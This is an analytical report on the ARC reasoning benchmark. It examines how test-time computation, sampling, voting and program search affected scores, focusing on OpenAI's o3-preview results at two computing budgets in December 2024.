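# Search, Computation and Cost per Task in the ARC Benchmark

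## ARC puzzles, fluid intelligence and computation at test time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019 to test whether a person or a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of OpenAI's model o3 with two computing budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with the smaller budget and 87.5% with one about 172 times as large. The dispute is over whether the extra 12 points show more of the ability Chollet set out to measure, or only the effect of more spending.

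### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle, or task, consists of a few pairs of input and output grids and at least one input grid without an output. An unstated rule turns each input into its output. The solver has to infer the rule from the pairs and then draw each missing output.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes an example on two-by-two grids. In the first pair, the input has one coloured cell in the top left corner, and the output has that colour in all four cells. The second and third pairs each start with a cell of a new colour in the bottom left corner, which again fills the output. The test input has one cell of a fourth colour in the bottom right corner, and the answer is a grid filled with that colour. None of the examples starts from that colour or that corner, so copying an earlier output does not work.

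Most tasks are much larger. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reported that tasks have 3.3 example pairs on average, with ten possible colours and grids of any size from a single cell to 30 by 30. In one task, a red shape moves across the grid until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver continues a diagonal line that rebounds when it meets a red obstacle. Later tasks combine several such steps. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.

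The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and get every cell right. A 30 by 30 grid with one wrong cell scores zero. If a task has more than one test input, the solver must get all of them right. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, allow people and machines two attempts at each test input. The 2019 rules allowed three, which Chollet considered enough to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid.

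This limit applies to the answers a solver submits, not to those it drafts and discards first. The 2019 paper sketches a solver that would generate many candidate rules, rank them, and submit the outputs of the best three.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version of the benchmark and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The second figure may be somewhat high. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on candidate tasks for the second version and found an average completion time of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds, with a median of 2.2 minutes for the tasks that people solved. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each correct task, which gave them a reason to work quickly. Based on these figures, the newer puzzles take people about five to ten times as long as the older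 ones.

ARC Prize describes its tasks as easy for humans, but not everyone solves all of them. At least two members of the public solved each task in the second version. Across all the attempts on those tasks, people got 66% of the test inputs right.

### Fluid intelligence and memorisation

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that a person's knowledge and practised skills do not cover. Crystallised intelligence is the use of what a person has learned, such as vocabulary or school algebra. The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the two terms in 1943.

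Cattell's former student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle about a hospital with 100 patients. Some patients have one leg and wear one shoe. The rest have two legs, and half of them are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can write *x* for the number of one-legged patients and calculate *x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 = 100. A child who has never learned algebra might instead notice that the two-legged patients also wear one shoe each on average, so 100 patients wear 100 shoes. Since both methods give the same number, we can't tell from a correct answer alone which ability the solver used.

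Chollet saw the same difficulty in tests of AI. A person has to learn chess to play it well, so strong play is evidence of a more general ability. A chess program, however, may play just as well because its programmers supplied the skill. Chollet argued in his 2019 paper that developers can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like if they have unlimited training data or can build in unlimited prior knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills, and designed ARC so that preparation would help as little as possible.

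Several features of the puzzles serve this purpose. Each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical learning that works on large datasets. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because a developer might be able to reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The tasks also assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early, such as that objects persist when something covers them or that one shape can be inside another. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a test in English would disadvantage people who do not know English and AI systems without extensive training on text.

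Chollet acknowledged at the start that these precautions have limits. The original collection had only 1,000 tasks, and some of their concepts might overlap enough to allow a shortcut. A more serious weakness, described in *ARC-AGI-3*, appeared later. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and then train on the successful reasoning. With millions of puzzles, this training may cover so many of the possible tasks that few of the benchmark's own are still new to the model.

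ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC and no key to the colours, yet it used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much the exposure affected its score.

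### Versions and test sets

ARC now has three versions. Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 collection, need only a single rule. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in a task. Its designers tried to make it resistant to brute force, meaning a search through possible rules with little guidance about which are likely to be right. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions or stated goals, and its scoring compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people need.

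Each version has a set of public tasks and two unpublished sets. Developers may train on the public tasks, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system can handle new tasks.

The semi-private set is for commercial models such as o3. These models run on their owners' computers, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks over the internet. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but it accepts in its testing policy that some tasks may leak over time. Both o3 scores above come from the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1.

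Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. ARC Prize uses it for its yearly competition, where entries run on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, with no internet connection. This better protects the set from leaks, but excludes models available only through a company's servers.

The number of tasks in each set differs between versions. The figures for the first version come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, those for the second from the guide to the first two versions, and those for the third from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper.

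| Version | Public training tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 demonstration games | 55 games | 55 games |

### Tokens, samples and two ways to spend more

A language model can read the puzzle as text instead of as a picture. The task files store each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and the model can return its answer in the same form. In its standard tests on the first two versions, ARC Prize does not let the model run code or use other tools.

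Models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. Companies usually set prices per million tokens. A model produces its output one token at a time, and each token requires computation, so a long answer costs more than a short one.

Much of that output may be a chain of thought, which is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. For the two-by-two puzzle, the model might identify the coloured cell in each input, propose that the colour spreads to the whole grid, check this against all three pairs and then write out the solution. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting models to reason this way improved their results. OpenAI later built the practice into its models o1 and o3.

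A sample is one complete run of a model on a task, from reading the puzzle to giving an answer. The model usually chooses each token partly at random, so two samples from the same model on the same puzzle may follow different reasoning and end in different grids. The ARC rules allow two attempts, but this limit applies to submitted answers, so a system can produce hundreds of samples and submit only two answers.

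Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) describes the general idea as improving a fixed model by using more computation when it runs. There are two basic ways to do this, and a system can combine them.

One way to use more computation at test time is to let the model reason for longer within a single sample. Researchers call this sequential scaling, because later steps can build on earlier ones. For example, the model may find that its proposed rule fails on the third pair and try another. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to force longer reasoning. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. Inserting the same marker early makes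 the model stop reasoning and answer with whatever it has.

Commercial models often offer a choice of reasoning levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same model at several levels and joins the points with a line. The line typically flattens as reasoning time increases. Longer reasoning can also make an answer worse. One explanation in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) is that errors accumulate along the chain of reasoning.

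The other way, parallel scaling, is to take more samples. The model starts afresh each time, and a separate step selects from the results. The simplest method is to choose the most common answer, which suits ARC because two grids are either identical or not. But because the samples are independent, the model cannot use mistakes in one to improve another. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that a model unlikely to solve a problem in one try may need a very large number of samples to get one correct answer.

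The number of tokens a system writes for a task equals the number of samples times their average length. In the o3 test, ARC Prize recorded six samples per task at the smaller budget and 1,024 at the larger one. Dividing the token totals by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases, so the extra tokens at the larger budget came from more attempts rather than longer ones.

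Chollet's 2019 recommendations for a fair benchmark call for controls on training experience and a full list of the prior knowledge that the test assumes, but they set no limit on computation at test time. A developer who could not raise a score with training data might still be able to raise it somewhat by generating more samples.

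## The o3 test of December 2024 at two computing budgets

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published its test results for the model the same day. OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025, so ARC Prize now calls the version it tested in December o3-preview.

### Design and results

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it tested each set with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. Those tasks are separate from the public evaluation tasks.

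The semi-private scores are more informative about new tasks than the public scores, although they rest on a quarter as many tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that the semi-private set contained 100 new tasks, intended to match the private competition set in difficulty. The public evaluation tasks had been available for years, and Chollet and colleagues say that they have generally proved easier than the private ones.

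ARC Prize published the scores, token totals and times in the table below. The last column shows each token total divided by the number of tasks and samples.

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per task | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 | 56,000 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | 56,000 |
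| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not stated | 46,000 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not stated | 23,000 |

A score on 100 tasks can include a fraction because some tasks have more than one test input, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-2, which averages each task's share of correct test inputs. Under this rule, a system that gets one of two test inputs right earns half a point for the task.

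o3 achieved much of its improvement over earlier models with just six samples. In *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reproduces earlier ARC scores of 5% for GPT-4o, 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro. The six-sample o3 run scored about 26 points more than o1 pro, and the additional samples in the larger run added another 12.

However, that comparison combines the effects of a better model and more computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that even the smaller o3 budget was more than ten times that of the low-compute version of o1. The published results include no test of the two models at equal cost. The two o3 runs are easier to compare because they used the same model on the same tasks.

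### More samples of the same length

On the semi-private set, the average sample had 55,833 tokens at the smaller budget and 55,664 at the larger one, a difference of less than 1% that is within the rounding of the published totals. The number of samples rose from 6 to 1,024, or about 171-fold, which accounts for almost all of the 172-fold increase in computation.

The two configurations differed only in the number of samples, which some later descriptions obscure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, call them "low-effort" and "high-effort". For commercial models, effort usually refers to how long the model reasons before it answers, which was the same in both configurations. ARC Prize's own labels can also confuse readers, because its "high-efficiency" run used less computation and scored lower.

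o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at the smaller budget and 57 million at the larger one. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 250,000 and 43 million words.

The time per task rose only about elevenfold, from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes. OpenAI must have run many of the samples at the same time. The times may also be averages over tasks that ran side by side. Writing 56,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes would require about 700 tokens a second, which was very fast for a large model in 2024.

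The number of tokens per sample is uncertain because the rules allow two attempts at each test input, and ARC Prize does not explain whether its sample counts cover both attempts or apply to each one. If they apply to each attempt, the average is closer to 28,000 tokens per sample. The ratio between the two budgets is the same either way.

The public set's figures are harder to explain. Its token total rose from 111 million to 9.5 billion, a factor of about 86. With samples of constant length, it should have risen by a factor of 171, to about 19 billion. The smaller total would mean that the average sample shrank from about 46,000 tokens to 23,000, but no such drop occurred on the semi-private set.

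The smaller total is probably correct, because dividing the cost that ARC Prize first published for that run by Lambert's price for o1 tokens also gives 111 million tokens. The problem is more likely in the larger run. Its 9.5 billion tokens would allow about 514 samples per task if the samples were as long as those in the smaller run, so OpenAI may have used 512 samples instead of 1,024, or the published total may cover only half of the run. ARC Prize's report does not explain the difference, so the gain on the public set cannot yet be matched to a definite increase in computation.

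### The gain per doubling

The score on the semi-private set rose 11.8 points, from 75.7% to 87.5%, while computation increased about 171 times. That increase in computation is about 7.4 doublings, so the score rose by an average of about 1.6 points per doubling, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase.

Each doubling takes more samples than the one before. If every doubling raised the score by the same amount, going from 6 samples per task to 12 would have added 1.6 points with only six more samples, while the same gain would have taken 512 more when going from 512 to 1,024.

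The result looks more impressive if we count failures. Moving from the smaller budget to the larger one cut failures by about half on both sets, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set. If the semi-private failure rate fell evenly, each doubling of the computing budget removed about 9% of the remaining failures.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they suit different purposes. Halving the errors may matter most to someone who needs a reliable system. For someone who wants to know how much ability the additional computation added, the more relevant result is that 171 times as much computation changed the outcome on only about one task in eight.

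### Sampling error on 100 tasks

A different set of 100 tasks from the same source would have given somewhat different scores. If we treat each task as pass or fail, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 4.3 percentage points for the smaller run and 3.3 for the larger. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on each side of the score, is 67% to 84% for the smaller run and 81% to 94% for the larger.

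Both runs used the same 100 tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would have moved both scores in the same direction. The overlap between these ranges therefore doesn't show that the gain was chance. The useful evidence comes from the tasks on which the two runs had different results.

The published totals do not show how many tasks only one of the two runs solved. Suppose the larger run solved 12 tasks that the smaller run missed, and missed none that the smaller run solved. If the budget made no difference, each run would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks. The chance that the same run would solve all 12 is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 2,000.

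If the larger run instead gained 17 tasks and lost 5, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.7% of the time. Under either assumption, more samples probably helped.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. In the first case, the standard error of the difference is a little over 3 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 points, or 0.7 to 2.5 points per doubling. In the second case, the range is about 3 to 21 points. Mitchell writes that 100 tasks are not enough for strong conclusions, which is a fair objection to any precise claim about the rate of improvement.

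The results on the public set suggest that the gain is real. The second score is 8.7 points higher than the first, and with 400 tasks, the standard errors of the two scores are only 1.9 and 1.4 points. However, ARC Prize reported just one result for each set and budget. Running the same model again on the same tasks would change the scores a little, probably more with six samples than with 1,024.

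### How the samples became an answer

A system that produces 1,024 grids for a test input has to reduce them to no more than two answers. OpenAI has not published how o3-preview did this.

Mitchell understood the samples to be independent queries with the same prompt, from which the system returned the most common answer. Lambert inferred the same from OpenAI's earlier practice. In a chart in the company's first o1 announcement, part of each bar showed the result of a majority vote over 64 samples, according to the caption, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 pro used a similar method. This evidence supports a reasonable guess about o3, but it concerns only o1 and o1 pro.

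Chollet suggested at the time that o3 might search through possible chains of thought and use a second model to evaluate them. Lambert replied that the only evidence that OpenAI had added such a search was hearsay. The total of 57 million tokens for one task can be explained without a special mechanism. No model of the time could write a single answer of that length, but the total was divided among 1,024 separate samples of about 55,000 tokens each, which an ordinary reasoning model could produce.

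The constant sample length also supports Lambert's account of how the model generated its answers. It is weaker evidence about how the system chose among them, because a separate model could have ranked the finished grids, and the published token count might not include that model's tokens.

Users of the forum LessWrong also disagreed about how OpenAI had chosen o3's answers. The opening post of the thread *o3* argued that OpenAI must have done more than take the most common answer, because it was hard to see how a vote could make use of so much computation. A later commenter passed on a rumour that OpenAI had simply taken the most common answer, and inferred that any single sample had a low chance of being right on the tasks o3 solved only at the larger budget.

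This is plausible if the system did use a vote. The commenter also argued that 100 samples would not have been enough for those tasks. The test provides no evidence for that, because it had no run with 100 samples.

Later accounts have not settled the question. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize considered whether the released o3 used advanced sampling techniques, but called the idea speculative without details of the design. Chollet and colleagues summarised the December result in their paper on ARC-AGI-2, mentioning "significant computational resources at test time" but no method of selection.

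### ARC tasks in the training data

It is also unknown how much the 300 training tasks contributed to the scores. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" in its chart and wrote that it had not yet tested a version without ARC training. Neither its report of April 2025 nor its later summary of the result includes such a test.

The label led many readers to assume that OpenAI had prepared a special version for the benchmark. OpenAI staff disputed this. One said that the model was fully general, that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the company had done no further ARC-specific tuning on the final version.

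This answer leaves open how OpenAI used the tasks to train the model. A commenter in the *o3* thread first concluded from the staff statements that OpenAI had just included the 300 examples in its general training data. The commenter later thought reinforcement learning was more likely, but admitted to being confused. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This repeated practice would probably teach a model more about ARC than 300 examples mixed into a vast amount of other text.

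According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3-preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", whereas the December 2024 statement had referred to 75% of the public training set. Read literally, the newer wording covers more tasks, which could include some of the 400 public evaluation tasks used in the test. If so, the model would have seen those tasks beforehand. The newer wording is more likely just a looser description of the same 300 tasks, but ARC Prize does not comment on the difference.

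OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC. That model scored lower on the semi-private set, but the lower score doesn't show the effect of the training data, because the released o3 was a different model and, according to OpenAI, did not have the computation available to o3-preview.

Training on ARC matters most when comparing o3-preview with earlier models. Ord argues that an unknown part of o3-preview's lead over o1 came from this training. The training cannot by itself explain the 11.8-point difference in score between the two budgets, because both runs used the same trained model. It may still have affected how useful the extra samples were. If it made correct answers more frequent on difficult tasks, more samples would have given the system a better chance to pick them out.

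### Why two budgets do not fix a curve

The figure of 1.6 points per doubling is the average rate between two measurements. The score may not have risen by that amount at every doubling, and it might not continue to rise at that rate with more computation.

The table below shows three of these curves. The 78-sample column is halfway between the two budgets, counted in doublings. The last column extends each curve by another factor of 171, to about 175,000 samples. Only the scores for 6 and 1,024 samples were measured.

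| Assumed pattern | 6 samples | 78 samples | 1,024 samples | 175,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of points per doubling | 75.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 99.3% |
| The same share of failures removed per doubling | 75.7% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| A quick rise, then no further gain | 75.7% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

If the third pattern is correct, more than nine-tenths of the samples in the larger run added nothing. If the first is correct, the last doubling helped as much as the one before it, and a much larger budget would solve nearly all of the benchmark. ARC Prize wrote only that performance improves with computation "at least up to this level".

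The first pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. Ord explains that curves of this kind are usually S-shaped when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. They look almost straight between scores of about 20% and 80%, then flatten towards the top. The larger o3 run already scored above that range, so a straight line through the two scores is a poor guide to what a third, larger budget would achieve.

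We can't use scores from o1 to fill in the missing part of the curve, because o1 was a different model whose curve may have been different. Ord recommends that companies test old and new models over overlapping ranges of computation. For o3-preview, a third run with about 78 samples per task could have shown whether most of the gain came early. It would not have distinguished the first two patterns, because they differ by only one point at that sample size, which is too little to detect with 100 tasks.

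## How sampling and search raise a score

Extra samples raise a score only if one of them contains the right answer and the system then submits it. Methods for solving ARC tasks differ in how they produce candidates and how they choose among them, and both affect how much a larger computing budget can raise the score.

### One puzzle, four procedures

In a made-up puzzle with three example pairs, each output is its input flipped left to right, with every red cell turned blue. Green cells stay green. The solver has to make both changes to a fourth grid.

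The oldest approach is blind enumeration, or brute force. A programmer writes a library of grid operations, such as rotating a grid or replacing one colour with another, and the computer tries every combination until one turns the example inputs into their outputs. Suppose the library has 100 operations and the task requires mirroring the grid and recolouring it. No one-step program works, but two of the 10,000 two-step programs do, because the operations can be applied in either order. If the computer tries the two-step programs in random order, it will find one of these after about 3,300 attempts on average. It then runs that program on the test input and submits the result.

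Guided search uses a learned model, usually a neural network, to decide which candidates to try first. After training on other puzzles, the network might rank the operations by how well they suit the examples. If both correct operations are in its top five, the computer has at most 25 two-step programs to try. If either ranks lower, the search fails unless it continues down the list. A language model can instead write a whole program in a general language such as Python, without using the library of operations.

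In independent sampling with a vote, a language model writes one output grid per sample. If a task requires mirroring the grid and changing its red cells, some samples get both changes right. Others mirror the grid but leave the red cells unchanged, or copy a cell wrongly. The system submits the two most common grids, and nothing outside the model checks whether they follow from the examples.

In repeated refinement, the model builds each attempt on earlier ones. Suppose its first program only mirrors the grid. Software runs the program on the example inputs, compares the results with the known outputs and reports that some red cells should be blue. The model receives this feedback with its old program and adds a step that recolors those cells. The process repeats until the program gives the right output for every example. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* calls this a refinement loop.

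Many systems mix these procedures. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes one that uses a language model only to write the first batch of programs. A genetic algorithm produces all later candidates by changing programs at random and splicing parts of them together.

### How fast blind search grows

A library of 100 operations gives 100^*d* programs with *d* steps. The times in the table assume a computer that tests a million programs a second.

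| Steps | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | 1.7 minutes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 11.6 days |

Each extra step multiplies the work by 100, so a computer 100 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on program search for ARC, reports that such systems often stop at three or four steps for this reason.

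A programmer can shorten the programs by adding more powerful operations to the library. If one operation both mirrored a grid and turned red to blue, the puzzle above would take a single step. But a larger library also allows more combinations. Doubling it to 200 operations gives 16 times as many four-step programs. The programmer also does part of the solver's work in advance by guessing what the hidden tasks require.

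A program that used enumeration won the first ARC competition, which Kaggle held in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, wrote 142 functions for it that each turn one grid into another. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) explain in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* that the program chained these functions and stored the resulting grids in a graph, so it didn't have to process the same grid again when several chains led to it. Avoiding this repeated work matters because there are about 407 million possible chains of four functions. If no chain reproduced the example outputs exactly, the program combined stored grids to get as close as it could.

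Wind's entry solved 20.6% of the private tasks. According to *MADIL*, most other systems that searched a hand-made library scored under 10%.

The runner-up worked in much the same way. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell examined the code of both programs and found that each searched a fixed set of operations for a sequence that fitted the examples. Both also did better with extra examples, which they made by flipping the given grids or changing their colours. The researchers doubted that this kind of search would come close to human performance, even with far more operations.

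At the time of these results, enumeration scored well above language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored zero on ARC, according to ARC Prize's o3 report.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried to guide the search with DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs and trains a neural network to suggest which ones suit a task. Their version solved three times as many ARC tasks as an earlier DreamCoder attempt that did not use the network. They had also given it a richer programming language, so the improvement can't be attributed to the network alone.

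### The chance that one sample is right

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one sample. The chance that *k* independent samples all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one correct answer is 5.9% with six samples and over 99.9% with 1,024. The o3 test used these two sample counts, and the table shows how much the effect of going from six to 1,024 depends on how hard the task is.

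| Chance per sample | At least one right in 6 | At least one right in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages 1% over a test set with one sample per task may have a 1% chance on every task, in which case 1,024 samples would almost certainly include a right answer to each. Or it may always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the others, so extra samples would add nothing.

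Most test sets lie somewhere in between, which helps explain why scores often rise in a straight line when plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale. If as many tasks have a 0.1% to 1% chance of being solved by a single sample as have a 1% to 10% chance, and so on down the scale, then each tenfold increase in samples solves roughly the same number of additional tasks. The line flattens once few such tasks are left.

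Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. It differs from an ARC score because the rules allow only two submitted answers. If each grid had a 1% chance of being correct, a system that wrote 1,024 grids and submitted two at random would solve the task about 2% of the time, the same as if it had written only two. The extra 1,022 grids raise the score only if they help the system choose which two to submit.

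### When a vote works and when it fails

A vote works well when correct answers agree and mistakes do not. Suppose a model writes the correct grid 30% of the time and a different wrong grid each time it fails. Submitting the grids from two samples would solve the task 51% of the time. But 1,024 samples would contain about 307 copies of the correct grid and only one copy of each wrong grid, so a vote would almost never fail.

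Under the same assumption, voting can select the correct answer even when the model rarely gives it. If the model is right 1% of the time, 1,024 samples should contain about ten copies of the correct grid. The chance that the correct grid appears at least twice, and so beats every wrong grid, is over 99.9%.

Samples that misread a puzzle in the same way often produce the same wrong grid. In the mirror puzzle, suppose 45% of samples mirror the grid but leave the red cells alone, 30% change the colour but forget to mirror, and 20% do both correctly. The remaining 5% contain other mistakes. With 1,024 samples, the expected counts for the three common grids are about 461, 307 and 205. The system submits the two most common grids, which are both wrong.

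Here the extra samples lower the score. Two samples submitted without a vote would include the correct grid 36% of the time. A vote over 1,024 samples would almost never select it, even though it is nearly certain to be among them, because it comes third in the vote.

With enough samples, voting solves every task where the correct grid is one of the model's two most likely answers, but no others. If o3-preview chose its answers this way, its score would have levelled off at that share of tasks as OpenAI drew more samples.

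Changing the puzzle between samples can make a vote more reliable. Cole and Osman describe a method for doing this, which helped them win an ARC contest in 2023, in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). Their system transforms the puzzle, for instance by rotating it, and has the model answer each version. It then reverses the transformation in each answer and takes a vote. Correct answers match once they are turned back, while mistakes that depend on the grid's orientation will probably differ between versions. This raised the system's accuracy on private ARC tasks 2.6-fold, although part of that gain may come from having more answers.

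Another option is to replace the vote. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidates by having models work from text, pictures or code. Other models then read all the candidates' reasoning together and choose two grids. On the public tasks, this judging step solved seven more test cases than a majority vote on the same candidates and accounted for 13% of the system's total cost.

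The whole system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, at $38.99 per task, compared with 54.2% for the best single model at the time. Better selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong. This happened with all 29 candidates on one public task, in which coloured particles inside spaceship-like shapes have to move to the nose of each ship.

### Checking candidates on the examples

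A system can test a candidate program by running it on the example inputs, whose correct outputs are known, and discard it if any result is wrong. The system cannot check a grid that a model writes directly in this way, because the grid answers only the test input, whose correct output is unknown. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), Jeremy Berman gives this as the reason his system writes Python functions instead of grids.

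A model can reason about whether its grid fits the pattern, and a system can test the model by hiding one example output and asking the model to produce it. Success on that example is evidence that the model understands the puzzle in general, but its grid for the test input may still contain a mistake.

In the second case above, the check rejects programs that only mirror or only recolour, however often they are sampled, because they fail on the examples. A single correct program is then enough, so the chance of solving the task is close to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In its analysis of OpenAI's o1, ARC Prize similarly expected accuracy to keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as something outside the model could verify the answers.

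A program can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose none of the examples in the mirror puzzle had contained a green cell. "Turn red cells blue" and "turn all coloured cells blue" would then both fit the examples, but give different answers for a test input with green in it. Systems need a way to choose between such programs, for example by a vote among those that pass.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how often checking candidate programs against a task's examples selects the wrong one. Their system used the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 to write five candidate programs for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Ranking the programs by their results on the examples achieved about 95% of the score that always choosing the best program would have. In most failures, none of the five programs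 was correct.

Land, by contrast, considers selection the main difficulty. The two findings are compatible. Moghe and Chin had only five candidates per task, all of them programs that software could test. Many of Land's candidates were grids with written reasoning, and ARC-AGI-2 tasks allow more rules that are plausible but wrong.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

The best-known early test of large-scale sampling on ARC came in June 2024, six months before o3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes it in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). GPT-4o, which scored about 5% on ARC when used directly, wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each task. Greenblatt's software ran them on the examples and selected the 12 most promising programs that failed. GPT-4o then received their outputs and wrote about 3,000 revised versions in total. The software chose the answer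 by a vote among the programs that passed on all the examples.

This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three answers allowed, or 48% with two. A version with 2,048 programs per task scored 43% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Later models have surpassed these scores, but few other ARC experiments separate the effects of the steps so clearly.

Before any correction, each doubling of the number of programs in Greenblatt's method added about 3 points, nearly twice the average gain per doubling between o3-preview's two budgets. Greenblatt's scores were much lower, which left more tasks to gain, so the difference does not mean that his method used samples better.

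Better prompts also reduced the number of samples needed. With 1,024 programs per task, the first prompt solved 25% of tasks and the best prompt solved 30%. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach 37%. His mixture of prompts reached that score with about 5,000.

The correction step helped most, raising the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without it would have taken about 100,000 programs per task from the best prompt. By that estimate, about 3,000 corrections raised the score as much as more than 90,000 new attempts would have. The estimate extends a fitted line far beyond the largest run, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but correction would still have a large advantage if the estimate were off by several-fold.

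*MADIL* likens mass generation with language models to brute force. Greenblatt replied to this kind of objection that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work at all. So few programs could be enough only if GPT-4o's were already close to the right one. According to a commenter on Greenblatt's post, Chollet also classed the method as program search and considered a model's intuition the best way to keep such a search manageable. In the formula, a good model raises *p*, while a larger budget raises only *k*.

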